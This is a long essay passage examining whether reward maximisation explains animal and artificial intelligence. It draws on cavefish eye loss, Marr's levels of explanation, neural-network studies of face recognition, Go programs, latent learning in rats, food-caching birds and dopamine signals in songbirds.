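An ability that arose only as a by-product of others counts against the reward-is-enough hypothesis, because it does not serve the maximisation of reward. Silver and colleagues write of "most if not all" abilities, so a single by-product would not refute them. But if storytelling, music and mathematics were all by-products, reward would explain much less of human intelligence than they hope. An ability may be useful now and still have arisen as a by-product, just as spandrels were a by-product of building arches and artists later found a use for them.

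### Why cave fish lost their eyes

Lost abilities test a reward explanation better than existing ones, because researchers can use the explanation to predict where the losses should occur. The Mexican tetra is a small fish that lives in rivers and has an eyeless form that lives in at least 35 caves. According to *Cave evolution on repeat* (Richards, Moran and colleagues, 2026), the cave form evolved independently from at least two river lineages. The two forms can still interbreed, so biologists can cross them to see which traits are inherited together.

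If the reward is fitness, fish without eyes should leave more young in permanent darkness than fish with them. Eyes don't help fish find food there, but the eyes and the brain tissue that processes vision still use energy. This prediction can be tested. Full-sized eyes in a population that had lived for a very long time in a dark cave with little food, and with no newcomers from the river, would be evidence against it.

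The energy cost is real. Damian Moran and colleagues measured it in *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish* (2015). As Milius reported for Science News, they kept brains and eyes alive outside the body by flushing them with artificial blood, and compared how much oxygen they used. Vision took 15% of the resting energy use of a 1-gram fish, and 5% of that of an 8.5-gram fish, whose eyes and brain are smaller for its size. William Jeffery, a biologist who studies the same species, had expected a larger figure if saving energy was a main cause of blindness. Cave fish also economise in other ways. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2014), in *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism*, found that they use 27% less energy than river fish because their metabolism does not rise and fall over the day. (That figure comes from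 swimming fish, so it is not directly comparable with the 15%.)

It is less certain that the fish needed to save energy. Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023), in *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, report that few researchers have measured the food in these caves, and that Charles Breder, who knew the fish there well, doubted that food was scarce. They add that cave fish embryos still begin to build eyes, which later degenerate. Any large saving must therefore come from not maintaining eyes later in life.

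Two other genetic explanations also lead biologists to expect blind fish in dark caves. One is neutral mutation, a modern version of Darwin's idea that cave animals lost their eyes through disuse. In a river, selection removes mutations that damage the eye. In a cave nothing removes them, so they accumulate without benefiting the fish. Cartwright, Schwartz and colleagues (2017), in *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish*, modelled how far this could go. If blindness brings no advantage, the share of gene copies in the cave that cause it settles at about

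(mQ + u) / (m + u)

Here m is the fraction of the cave's fish that arrive from the river in each generation, Q is the share of blindness copies in the river, and u is the chance that a working copy mutates into a blindness copy. In a sealed cave, m is 0, so the share of blindness copies in the cave rises to 1 and mutation alone eventually makes the whole population blind. But if m is one in 10,000, Q is 1%, and u is one in a million, the share stops at about 2%, and nearly all the fish can see. The Mexican tetra's caves do receive river fish, and Cartwright and colleagues estimate that blind fish there must have had a fitness advantage of at least 0.5%, and possibly far more.

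Their model makes it likely that selection played a part, but it doesn't show what the advantage was, and the advantage may have had nothing to do with eyes. That possibility is the other rival explanation, pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits. Culver and colleagues describe a gene called *sonic hedgehog*, which is active over a wider area in the embryos of cave fish than in those of river fish. Changing its activity in experiments affects the number of taste buds and the size of the jaws as well as the eyes. Cave fish also swim towards vibrations, which helps them catch prey in the dark, and in crosses between the two forms this habit is linked to eye size. If selection favoured better taste or a better sense of vibration, blindness would be a by-product, much like a spandrel.

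The evidence for such links is mixed. Espinasa, Bibliowicz and colleagues (2014), in *Enhanced prey capture skills in Astyanax cavefish larvae*, found that young hybrids with smaller eyes were no better at catching prey in the dark than those with larger eyes. Richards and colleagues mapped the parts of the genome behind eye loss, short sleep, feeding and fat storage in three crosses, and found little overlap between the parts for different traits. They did not map taste buds or the attraction to vibrations, so eye loss may still be linked to those.

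Other cave fish may have lost their eyes for other reasons. Some blind electric fish can use up to a quarter of their energy to generate electric fields. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* infers from this that these fish have enough food and probably lost their eyes through neutral mutation. The inference is not conclusive, since a hungry animal might use a lot of energy on a sense it needs and still save energy by losing one it doesn't.

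Culver and colleagues think that selection and neutral mutation both contributed to eye loss in the Mexican tetra, and complain that most studies have shown only that one or the other was feasible. On any of these accounts, fitness explains why river fish have kept their eyes. It fully explains the loss in caves only if having eyes reduced fitness there enough to matter. Comparing equally isolated caves with different amounts of food would help to test this, because selection for saving energy should remove eyes faster where food is scarcer, while neutral mutation should remove them at the same rate regardless of food.

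### Four conditions

A reward explanation says something definite about an ability if it meets four conditions:

1. **Researchers identify the reward independently of the behaviour.** Engineers can read a machine's reward in its program. Biologists can count a fish's surviving young, or make a squirrel hungrier by withholding food.
2. **They name environments where the ability should be absent.** Eyes should disappear in dark caves, and a costly memory for nuts should be poorer where squirrels easily find nuts without it.
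3. **Changing the reward or the environment changes the ability.** According to Silver and colleagues, the method behind AlphaZero, rewarded only for winning, produced different skills in chess from those it produced in Go.
4. **They distinguish the ability from by-products.** Losing this ability alone, with the others intact, should reduce the reward.

Specialised goals need the same checks, because they are just as easy to invent afterwards. Delgado and Jacobs watched squirrels bury each species of nut separately. Anyone could say the squirrels had a goal of sorting nuts, and that goal would fit the behaviour perfectly. Explaining memory by a goal of remembering is closer to circular than explaining it by hunger, much as Molière's doctor explained that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. A specialised goal becomes informative when it is based on something other than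 the behaviour it explains. For example, a researcher who knows how often thieves find nuts and how quickly squirrels forget them could calculate how far apart the nuts ought to be, then measure the actual distances.

It is harder to predict where an ability should be absent using specialised goals than using reward maximisation. The goal of recognising objects by sight is the same in a dark cave as in a sunlit river, so it doesn't explain why fish in the cave would go blind.

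## What does a specialised goal explain, and what does it leave out?

The goal of recognising objects by sight can't explain why cave fish went blind, but it explains much about a working eye. For example, the eye needs a lens or something similar, because otherwise the light from every object would spread over the whole retina and no object would have an outline. A biologist can work this out without knowing what the animal eats or whether it is hungry.

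Specialised goals also make abilities easier to measure. Nobody can add up everything a squirrel's memory does for it over a lifetime, but Jacobs and Liman could score its recall using ten hazelnuts and a wait of a few days. Silver and colleagues grant that AI researchers had considerable success with perception once they treated it as learning from labelled examples, but they complain that such a goal leaves the question of why the ability arises "side-stepped".

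### What counts as an answer to "why"

The neuroscientist David Marr thought that an exact account of a task could itself answer a "why" question. In *Vision* (1982), he distinguished three levels of explanation for systems that process information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that computation suits the task. The algorithmic level covers the steps it follows and the form in which it stores information. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps.

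Marr's example was a cash register, which adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what people expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and should not change the price of anything else. The total should not depend on the order in which goods reach the till, or on whether the customer pays for them together or in two batches. Addition meets these conditions. With multiplication, a £3 bag of nuts and a £4 bag would cost £12 together but £7 in separate purchases. This explains why the machine adds, but not why there are shops or why they charge for goods.

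Biologists had already separated questions of this kind. In 1961 Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler had left New Hampshire for the south on the night of 25 August. Shorter days had made the bird ready to migrate, and a mass of cold air had triggered its departure. Mayr called these proximate causes, which act within the animal's own life. But warblers eat insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter, so selection had favoured birds that flew south when the days grew shorter. Mayr called these ultimate causes.

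Two years later Niko Tinbergen listed four questions to ask about any behaviour. For a squirrel's memory they are:

- **Mechanism:** what happens in the squirrel's brain when it remembers a nut?
- **Development:** how does its memory change as it grows up and practises?
- **Survival value:** how does remembering help it to survive and leave young?
- **Evolutionary history:** what kind of memory did its ancestors have, and how did that change?

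Questions about mechanism and development are proximate, while those about survival value and evolutionary history are ultimate. A specialised goal doesn't fully answer any of the four. It helps with mechanism, because researchers who know what the brain has to achieve know better what to look for. It also partly explains survival value by showing that some feature of the memory does its job well, but biologists still have to show that the job itself benefits the animal.

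Silver and colleagues' complaint is therefore half right. A specialised goal can explain why a mechanism has its features, given the task, but not why the animal has that task. Their own explanation, reward maximisation, has a similar gap, because it can explain the task but not the reward. Hunger explains why a squirrel looks for nuts, but something else, presumably fitness, has to explain why squirrels get hungry.

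### Asking why with trained networks

Marr's kind of explanation is hard to apply to tasks such as recognising faces, where nobody can work out the best solution by hand. But researchers can now train an artificial neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, to recognise faces. Training adjusts the strength of the connections until the program does the task well. Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023), in *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains*, recommend checking whether networks trained on a human task develop the same peculiarities as people who perform it. If they do, the task itself may explain the peculiarities, since the networks did not go through human evolution or childhood.

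Turning a picture upside down makes faces much harder to recognise, but has less effect on most other objects. Psychologists long took this as a sign that the brain treats faces in a special way. In 2023 Dobs, Kanwisher and two co-authors reported that networks trained to recognise faces have the same difficulty, but networks trained to recognise objects do not. They also trained a network on upside-down faces, and it did worse on upright ones. A network trained to tell cars apart did worse on upside-down cars. The effect therefore seems to come from learning to tell similar things apart in one orientation, as people do with faces.

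Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) used the same approach in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* to ask why the human brain processes faces and objects in separate areas. The separation might be an accident of evolution, or it might work better than shared processing. They trained two networks of identical design, one on faces and one on objects, and each did poorly on the other's task. The features that distinguish a chair from a dog are evidently not much use for telling two people apart.

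Dobs and colleagues then trained a third network to recognise both faces and objects, without reserving any part of it for either task. To test whether it had divided the work anyway, they borrowed a method from neurology, where doctors learn what a brain area does from patients who have lost it. They switched off the units that mattered most for faces and measured how well the network still recognised faces and objects, then did the same with the units that mattered most for objects. In the later stages of processing, switching off either set mainly impaired the task it mattered most for, so the network had formed largely separate systems for faces and objects. Networks trained on other categories of image also divided the work, to varying degrees, and the researchers conjecture that brains do the same.

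The brain seems to have two stores of words, one that links a word's sound to the movements of speech and one that links its sound to meaning. *A tale of two lexica* reports that a network trained on either link did poorly on the other, which suggests that two stores may work better than one.

In these experiments, the third network formed separate systems for faces and objects during a single round of training on both tasks. This weakens the argument that separate brain areas for faces and objects are evidence of separate goals. The experiments do not show that a single reward would have been enough, because the researchers chose the two tasks and supplied labels for both. They also do not explain why people need to recognise so many faces.

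A match between a network and a brain also shows only that a task could have produced some feature. Another task might have produced it too, so the networks trained on objects are an important comparison. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* instead fitted networks to the measured activity of particular brain areas, without training them on a task. The network fitted to an area known for responding to faces identified faces better than networks fitted to other areas, and better than a network trained on a task. This supports the view that the area's job is to identify faces.

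A specialised goal leaves open how a brain area does its job. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* describes a continuing debate about the part of a monkey's brain that recognises objects. Some researchers think it has mechanisms for faces alone, while others think it processes every kind of object in the same way. People distinguish parts of a face best when they see them in a whole, upright face, which suggested to some researchers that the brain detects a face before it processes the details. Researchers can use a network to show that such a division would be efficient, but they have to record from neurons to find out whether it exists.

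Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2023), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, report that neural networks have drawn praise as the best current models of how the brain processes information and criticism for what they fail to explain. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, traces much of the controversy to disagreement about what counts as scientific progress. Judged by Marr's levels, a network whose units work nothing like neurons explains implementation poorly, but it may still explain well why a feature suits a task.

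### Many goals in one brain

So far, the goals have been descriptions that researchers use. A brain might also contain many goals of its own. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, proposed this in terms of cost functions. A cost function is a number that measures how badly a system is doing, and learning reduces it, just as learning from reward increases reward. Marblestone and colleagues put forward three hypotheses:

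1. The brain adjusts itself to reduce cost functions.
2. These differ from one brain area to another and change as the animal grows up. One area might reduce errors of movement while another reduces surprise at what the eyes see.
3. Learning takes place in structures that already suit particular problems, such as storing memories.

The first hypothesis, like the claim that everything maximises some reward, could easily be empty. Marblestone and colleagues point out that physicists can describe even the laws of physics as minimising something. They therefore make a stronger claim, that the brain can work out how each neuron should change to reduce a cost and can specify which cost each network of neurons has to reduce.

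Their main argument is that a child without such help might not learn to see things that matter to people, such as where somebody is looking. Nobody labels most of what an infant sees, and a general search for patterns could miss these things because they make little difference to the image as a whole.

A computer model that Ullman, Harari and Dorfman published in 2012 shows how a small built-in bias could solve this problem. The model starts with a crude detector for events in which one thing makes another move. The mover is often a hand, so the model learns what hands look like from these events. It then learns to judge where people are looking, based on the assumption that faces tend to point towards hands. The learned detector is better than the crude one because it also uses other cues, such as a hand's shape and its position on the body, and each cue helps to improve the others.

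Marblestone and colleagues suggest that face recognition could develop in the same way. Babies are drawn from birth to patterns with two dark dots above a line, which a very simple circuit could detect. Frogs have a retinal circuit that detects insects, so evolution can evidently build such circuits. It may also be easier for evolution to specify a goal that helps an animal quickly learn a skill than to specify the finished skill.

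This proposal is compatible with explaining every ability by fitness. In Mayr's terms, the many cost functions would be proximate causes, and their contribution to survival and reproduction would be the ultimate cause. The proposal conflicts only with the stronger idea that a brain learns only from a single reward received during life. Silver and colleagues also allow a learner to pursue subgoals that help it earn reward, so the remaining dispute is over how many of those subgoals evolution has fixed in advance.

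The evidence is still thin. Marblestone and colleagues wrote in 2016 that it was "far from established" which processes in the brain come from reducing cost functions and which come from genes or other kinds of self-organisation. *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* lists three things engineers design in a neural network: its objective, its learning rule and its architecture. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone argues that AI researchers have largely mastered learning rules and architectures but have neglected objectives, which they could learn more about by studying brains.

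The essay cites newer findings in support. In 2023 Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which Marblestone thinks contain much of the machinery for producing training signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of neuron that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, and each kind sends signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre. The flies are better evidence because their separate signals go to separate places where learning happens. The mouse regions also control breathing, sleep and body temperature, which might require many cell types even if these regions produced no training signals.

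A rival idea is that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has one very general goal. Each area might learn to predict any part of its input from the rest of that input. Areas would then differ because they receive different signals, not because they have different goals. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone described this possibility to Patel and said that "no one knows" what the cortex minimises as it learns.

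### A crocodile or a log?

Silver and colleagues also object that a specialised goal can measure the wrong thing. The usual goal for perception is to label as many objects correctly as possible, but they point out that the harm from mistaking a crocodile for a log depends on whether the animal making the mistake is walking or swimming, and on whether it would then fight or flee.

Suppose that a swimmer sees a long brown shape, and that 5% of such shapes are crocodiles. The most accurate label is "log", which is right 95% of the time. Suppose also that a crocodile attack costs 100 and a detour costs 1. Swimming straight on costs 0.05 × 100 = 5 on average, so the detour is better. For somebody in a sturdy boat, an attack might cost only 2. Going straight on then costs 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, and the detour is a waste of effort. Over 100 such shapes, the totals are:

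| | Treat every shape as a log | Treat every shape as a crocodile |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 95 | 5 |
| Cost to the swimmer | 500 | 100 |
| Cost to the person in the boat | 10 | 100 |

The number of correct labels is the same for the swimmer and the person in the boat, although they should do opposite things. Accuracy gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, so it doesn't measure how serious each one is.

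A defender of specialised goals can reply that accuracy was merely a poor choice of goal. A perceptual system could report a probability instead of a label. Let q be the probability of a crocodile that it reports, and give it a penalty of (1 − q)² when the shape is a crocodile and q² when it is a log. Its average penalty is

0.05(1 − q)² + 0.95q²

The average penalty is 0.05 if the system always reports 0, and 0.25 if it always reports one half. It is lowest, 0.0475, when the system reports 5%. The penalty refers only to crocodiles and logs, not to swimmers, boats or detours, yet it trains the system to give the probability that both the swimmer and the person in the boat need. The swimmer should make a detour whenever that probability is above 1%, and the person in the boat only when it is above 50%. The same report would also help someone who was looking for firewood, or who later took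 up photographing crocodiles. A system that had learned only when a swimmer should make a detour would be of little use to either of them.

This is a strong reply, and the theorem about world models supports it by showing that an agent that is good at enough different goals must contain the probabilities those goals depend on. But somebody still has to decide which probabilities the system should learn. A person looking for a seat needs to know whether a log is rotten, and no brain can store the answer to every question that might matter.

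The penalty also doesn't reflect which mistakes matter to the swimmer. If the true probability is 2% and the system reports 0.5%, the mistake adds only 0.000225 to its average penalty. But the swimmer will go straight on, with an average loss of 2, when a detour would have meant a loss of 1. If the true probability is 60% and the system reports 45%, the mistake adds a hundred times as much to the penalty, but the swimmer rightly makes a detour either way. A system with limited capacity would therefore use most of it to reduce mistakes that make no difference to the swimmer.

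Looking again also takes time and energy, as Silver and colleagues note. Suppose that a second look reduces reward by 0.5 and settles what the shape is. The swimmer would then lose 0.5 for the look, plus 1 for a detour in the 5% of cases where there is a crocodile. The average loss is 0.55, which is better than losing 1 by always making the detour. The person in the boat should not look again, because going straight on loses only 0.1. Both know that the probability of a crocodile is 5%, so whether each should look again depends on how much reward they would lose in an attack.

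### Joining the parts

In the crocodile example, multiplying a probability by a loss is enough to join perception and decision. Abilities that researchers have defined separately are rarely so easy to combine, as the Go programs before AlphaZero show.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. GNU Go, a free program, used separate modules to find moves that would capture stones, rescue them, connect them or enlarge its territory. It valued each move based on the reasons in its favour and played the one with the highest value. Programs built this way were weak for decades. In 1998, strong players could still beat them after giving them a head start of 25 to 30 stones.

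Go is difficult to split into separate problems partly because the areas of the board affect one another. Mathematicians can solve some endings exactly by dividing the board into regions and analysing each on its own, but only when the regions have become independent. Earlier in the game, one stone can threaten an enemy group on its left and protect a friendly group on its right. A module that examines only one side will undervalue the stone.

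The modules also lack a common measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two moves remain near the end of a game. The safe move gains 3 points. The risky move has an 80% chance of gaining 8 points and a 20% chance of losing 10, so it gains 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 10 = 4.4 points on average. A module whose goal is territory will always choose the risky move. But a player who is otherwise 5 points ahead does better with the safe move, which guarantees a win, than with the risky one, which wins only 80% of the time. If the player is 5 points behind, the risky move is better because it still wins 80% of the time, while the safe move is certain to lose. No fixed rule for trading points against safety is right for both players, whereas the goal of winning determines the best move for each.

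A common goal doesn't have to replace the specialised parts, though. From 2006, programs such as MoGo judged a move by playing out many partly random games from it and counting how many they won. They still used patterns that people had written by hand to make those games more realistic. Counting wins gave the programs a single measure for comparing moves, and they became much stronger. (AlphaZero later did without the hand-written patterns as well.)

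A brain with many cost functions has a similar problem. Marblestone and colleagues suggest that it needs special systems to deliver the right training signal to the right area at the right time. Those systems would keep the training signals separate, but they would not determine how much safety a squirrel should give up for food. Natural selection can set this trade-off over generations without any part of the brain comparing the two goals, because squirrels that balance them poorly leave fewer young.

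## Do animals acquire their abilities by learning from reward?

A squirrel's memory could come from natural selection or from learning during its lifetime. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that Silver and colleagues do not clearly distinguish the two. He argued that if the reward is fitness and evolution maximises it, the hypothesis is trivial, because perception and language obviously evolved. If the reward is a single brain signal that each animal learns from during its life, he argued, the hypothesis is worth debating but mostly false. Brains also learn by predicting what they will sense next, use several reward signals, and contain circuits that genes have largely wired in advance.

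Fitness does not automatically explain every trait. Cave fish, for example, may have lost their eyes partly through neutral mutation. Calling the evolutionary claim trivial is therefore slightly unfair, though biologists already accepted that natural selection produced eyes without needing a new hypothesis. The claim that animals acquire their abilities by learning from reward during their lifetimes is bolder, and psychologists have been testing versions of it for about a century.

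### A maze without food

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put hungry rats into a maze of 14 T-junctions, once a day each. One arm of each junction led onwards and the other was a dead end, so a rat that turned at random had one chance in 16,384 of getting through without a mistake. Some rats found food at the end every day and made fewer mistakes as the days went by. Others never found any and improved only slightly. The rest first found food on day 11. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, these rats did as well on day 12 as the rats that had found food every day.

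By then the late-fed rats had eaten in the maze once and the always-fed rats eleven times. If the rats had learned their turns from being fed, the late-fed rats should have been ten days behind. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the late-fed rats had learned the layout while exploring and had no reason to use it until there was food. Psychologists call this latent learning.

However, the rats may have had a hidden reward. The experimenters took each rat out of the maze when it reached the end. *Tell me why*, a review of research on memory, treats getting out as a small reward, which would explain why even the never-fed rats improved a little. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, a survey of 48 introductory psychology textbooks, calls it a mistake to teach that such experiments prove unequivocally that animals can learn without reinforcement.

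*Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) describes an older experiment that partly separates the effect of exploring a maze from the effect of getting out of it. Some rats explored an empty maze and always left it from the place where food would later be. Others explored for as long, but the experimenters lifted them out from wherever they were. Once the experimenters added food, the rats that had always left from its location learned fastest, as expected if getting out is a reward. But the rats lifted out from anywhere also learned faster than rats that had never explored, and getting out could not have taught them the way to the food.

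Menezes and colleagues also built a reinforcement-learning program that shows latent learning. As the program explores, it learns how often it can expect to visit each place from where it is now, and gives later visits less weight. It needs no reward for this. Once it finds food, it works out how good it is to be in any place:

value of a place = sum over all places of (expected visits × reward there)

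Suppose the program has explored a corridor from A through B to C, and each step of delay reduces the weight of a visit by a tenth. Starting from A, the weighted visits it expects are 1 to A, 0.9 to B and 0.81 to C. If it then finds food worth 5 at C, it can immediately value B at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and A at 0.81 × 5 = 4.05. The simplest kind of reward learner has no such map, so it raises only the value of B on its first run to the food and raises the value of A on the next run. In a maze with 14 junctions, it would need 14 perfect runs before the food made any difference to its first turn.

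In the simulations, some programs explored for 50 runs without reward and then had 50 runs with a reward at the goal. They reached the goal sooner than programs that received the reward from the start. As with the rats, exploration that ended at the future goal helped most.

Reward cannot have trained the program's map, because every reward was zero while the program was exploring. Its designers gave it another objective, which was to predict where it would go next. A defender of the reward-is-enough hypothesis can fairly point out that this is a reinforcement-learning program, and that the map is useful only because it leads to food. But the value of food explains why a map is worth having, not how the program got one. The same is probably true of Tolman's rats.

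Mice also learn faster than food or water rewards alone would seem to explain. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), mice roamed a labyrinth, making about 2,000 decisions an hour. After ten rewards, they could make a series of correct choices equivalent to picking one route out of 1,024. They learned about a thousand times faster than mice do in standard laboratory tasks with two options.

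### Blaming the right thing

Animals learn some pairings of event and outcome more readily than others. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise whenever they licked it. They then gave some rats an electric shock to the feet and made others ill with radiation or an injection of lithium. When they later tested the taste separately from the light and noise, the shocked rats mainly avoided water that came with the light and noise, while the rats that had been ill mainly avoided sweet water.

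This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that rats learn from a single number. Suppose that shock and illness both give a reward of −10, an invented value. If a rat learned only from that number, it should blame the sweet taste and the flash that came before the harm in the same proportions in both cases. The rats did not, so their learning must depend on the kind of harm as well as the amount. The explanation can't be that tastes are simply easier to learn about than lights, because the shocked rats learned more about the lights.

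Several journals rejected the paper, and it did have a real weakness, because the experiment had no control groups, as Domjan (2015) points out in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*. Shock might temporarily make rats wary of lights and noises, and illness might make them wary of new tastes, without any learned association. Miller and Domjan found in 1981 that both effects exist but soon fade. The effect of a shock was gone within five minutes, and that of a lithium injection within six hours.

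They then ruled these effects out with a single training trial. Each rat licked a spout that gave either a flash of light or a sweet taste, and then received a shock, lithium to make it ill, or a harmless injection. The next day the experimenters gave lithium to the rats they had shocked and shocked the rats they had made ill, so that all these rats had suffered both. Four days later, rats trained with light and shock almost completely avoided the light, and rats trained with taste and illness almost completely avoided the taste. Rats trained with light and illness, or with taste and shock, had apparently learned nothing.

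Silver and colleagues could reply that nausea and pain are observations as well as punishments, so an agent can use the difference between them. They also accept that animals have inborn knowledge, and an expectation that nausea comes from food would be useful inborn knowledge for a rat. In 1982 Gemberling and Domjan reported that one-day-old rats similarly linked taste with illness and texture with shock. Rats that young had had little time to learn what usually causes a stomach ache. Rats can also link a taste to an illness that starts hours later. Domjan notes that nobody has found learning over delays of four to six hours in any other situation.

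The rats still needed the illness to learn which taste to avoid. But an inborn disposition, presumably the result of selection, made them associate the illness with the taste.

Inborn tendencies can even override a reward. Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner who trained animals for amusement parks, taught a raccoon to put coins in a box for food. When it had two coins, it would often rub them together, sometimes for minutes, much as raccoons handle food. This delayed its meal, so a raccoon that learned only from food should have stopped, but the Brelands reported that the habit got worse.

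### Memory for winter

Birds that store food can be used to test the earlier prediction that animals living on scattered stores should have better memories. Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, hides tens of thousands of pine seeds in thousands of places each autumn and depends on them in winter. In 1995, Olson, Kamil and colleagues compared it with three species of jay that rely less on stored food. The nutcrackers did better than the jays at remembering locations, but not at remembering colours. If they were just cleverer or hungrier, they should have done better at both.

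Among mountain chickadees, small songbirds of western North America, those that live higher up have longer winters, and Vladimir Pravosudov's research group found that they store more food and have better spatial memory than those lower down. The group tests wild birds with rings of eight feeders that recognise each bird by a tag on its leg. Each bird can get food from only one feeder, and the researchers count how many wrong feeders it visits before the right one. Welklin, Sonnenberg and colleagues reported in *Spatial cognitive ability is associated with longevity in food-caching chickadees* (2024) that among 227 birds, those that visited fewer wrong feeders lived longer.

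This is unusually direct evidence that selection favours memory, although good health might explain both the high scores and the long lives. Selection changes a population only if the birds inherit some of the difference in memory. Roth, LaDage and colleagues tested this in 2012 with black-capped chickadees, a closely related species, by hand-raising young birds from harsh and mild climates in identical conditions. The two groups still differed in memory and in the number of neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for spatial memory.

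Every chickadee in the feeder test learned from reward, because it found out which feeder was its own by getting food there. This learning explains how a bird knows where to go. Selection helps explain how quickly it learns and how much it remembers, since inherited differences affect both.

### Is there a general intelligence in animals?

People who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on others, and psychologists call what the scores have in common general intelligence. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik argued in *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017) that other animals have it too, particularly rodents and primates. In one experiment, Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five different learning tasks and found that a single factor accounted for 38% of the variation in their scores. If most abilities were as specialised as the nutcracker's memory, an animal's score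 on one kind of test would be of little use in predicting its score on another.

Burkart and colleagues also cautioned that an adult animal's apparently specialised ability may come from years of practice using a general ability to learn, as reading does in people. This explanation would fit the reward-is-enough hypothesis well, but it is less likely for the chickadees, because differences remained in birds that grew up in identical conditions.

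In one of the replies published with the paper, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues objected that general intelligence does not help to explain how cognition evolved. A factor of this kind summarises correlations and need not correspond to anything in the brain. For example, if some mice are hungrier or less frightened than others, they may do better on every task that involves food. The correlations may also be weak. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) collected 555 of them from research on animals and found an average of 0.185. At that level, an animal's score on one test accounts for only about 3% of the variation in scores on another.

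Even a strong general factor would not show that animals learn from a single reward, since Tolman's rats may have used a general ability when they learned without food. Specialised abilities also do not refute the claim that everything serves fitness. The chickadee's memory is specialised, and there is better evidence that it helps the bird survive than there is for most general abilities.

### Two signals for one song

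Byrnes's main example of an animal that needs more than one reward signal is a young songbird. The problem arises in four steps:

1. The bird listens to an adult and remembers its song.
2. When the bird sings, a circuit in its brain compares the sound with that memory and gives it a score, say from 0 to 10.
3. The circuit that shapes the song needs more reward for a higher score, so that it repeats the variations that sounded better.
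4. The circuit that chooses between practising and looking for food needs more reward for practising when the score is low, because a bad singer has the most to gain from practice.

Each circuit needs its own signal, because no single signal works for both. If both circuits receive the score, a bird that scores 2 gets little reward from practising, so it leaves to look for food and stays a bad singer, while a bird that scores 9 practises needlessly. If both receive 10 minus the score, the bird practises at the right times but learns to sing badly.

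Researchers have found good evidence for the signal that shapes the song. Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016) played bursts of noise over certain notes while zebra finches sang, so that the birds seemed to hear themselves make mistakes. Neurons that release dopamine into the song circuit became less active after a distorted note, and more active when a note that was often distorted was left undistorted. The birds received no food for singing well. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine also follows the quality of the song in young finches that are learning it naturally. There is less evidence for a separate signal that makes bad singers practise more, and for this Byrnes relied on a hypothesis from the neuroscientists Michale Fee and Jesse Goldberg.

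A defender of the single reward could in principle resolve this conflict by making the reward mating instead of singing well at this moment. Practice would then bring a later reward, as burying a nut does, and a bad singer would gain most from it. But a zebra finch has to learn its song before it has ever mated, so it cannot discover by trial and error that practice helps it mate. A built-in way to evaluate songs lets it start practising at once.

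### Why perception should not aim at reward

Perception is also hard to explain as learning from reward. Byrnes imagines a camper who wakes to see a huge spider running closer. If the whole brain changed in whatever way made such an unpleasant experience less likely, the camper might learn to close the tent. But the visual system might also learn not to recognise spiders, which would prevent the unpleasant experience just as well.

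Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a camper who sees a spider loses 1 point to fear but can avoid the spider. An unseen spider bites one time in 200, and a bite loses the camper 100 points. Missing a spider then loses only 0.5 points on average, so a visual system trained on reward would learn not to see them. The designer could raise the penalty for a bite to 1,000 points, which raises the average loss to 5 points and makes seeing spiders worthwhile. However, the camper would have to miss about 200 spiders before the first bite gave any evidence of this, and a real bite might be fatal. Perception is safer if it learns from something other than reward, such as how well it predicts what comes next.

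Experiments on mice suggest that much learning happens without reward. Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, had mice run on a ball through virtual corridors with different textures on the walls, such as leaves or circles. Thirsty mice could get water in one of two corridors. Other mice, which were not thirsty, ran through the same corridors without water. The team recorded about 20,000 to 90,000 neurons at a time in the visual areas of the brain. With training, many more neurons in one group of these areas came to respond differently to the two textures, and the increase was similar with and without water. It did not occur in mice that had seen only striped walls.

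The mice may have enjoyed running, but such a hidden reward explains less here than in Tolman's maze. The two corridors were equally rewarding for the mice that got no water, so telling leaves from circles earned them no extra reward.

Unrewarded experience also helped the mice learn a rewarded task later. In a further experiment, 11 mice spent ten days running through the textured corridors without rewards, 7 ran through striped ones, and 5 had no such experience. All of them then trained for five days to lick for water in one of two textured corridors. By the end all three groups could do it well, but the mice that already knew the textures learned faster. However, only in mice that had trained with water, Zhong and colleagues found neurons at the front of the visual areas whose activity built up as the mouse approached an expected drink and fell when the drink arrived.

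### What dopamine tells the brain

Dopamine is the best evidence that brains do learn from reward in much the way that reinforcement-learning programs do. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that were waiting for juice, and found that the neurons responded less to the juice than to the difference between what the monkey got and what it expected. This difference is the reward prediction error:

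δ = r + γV′ − V

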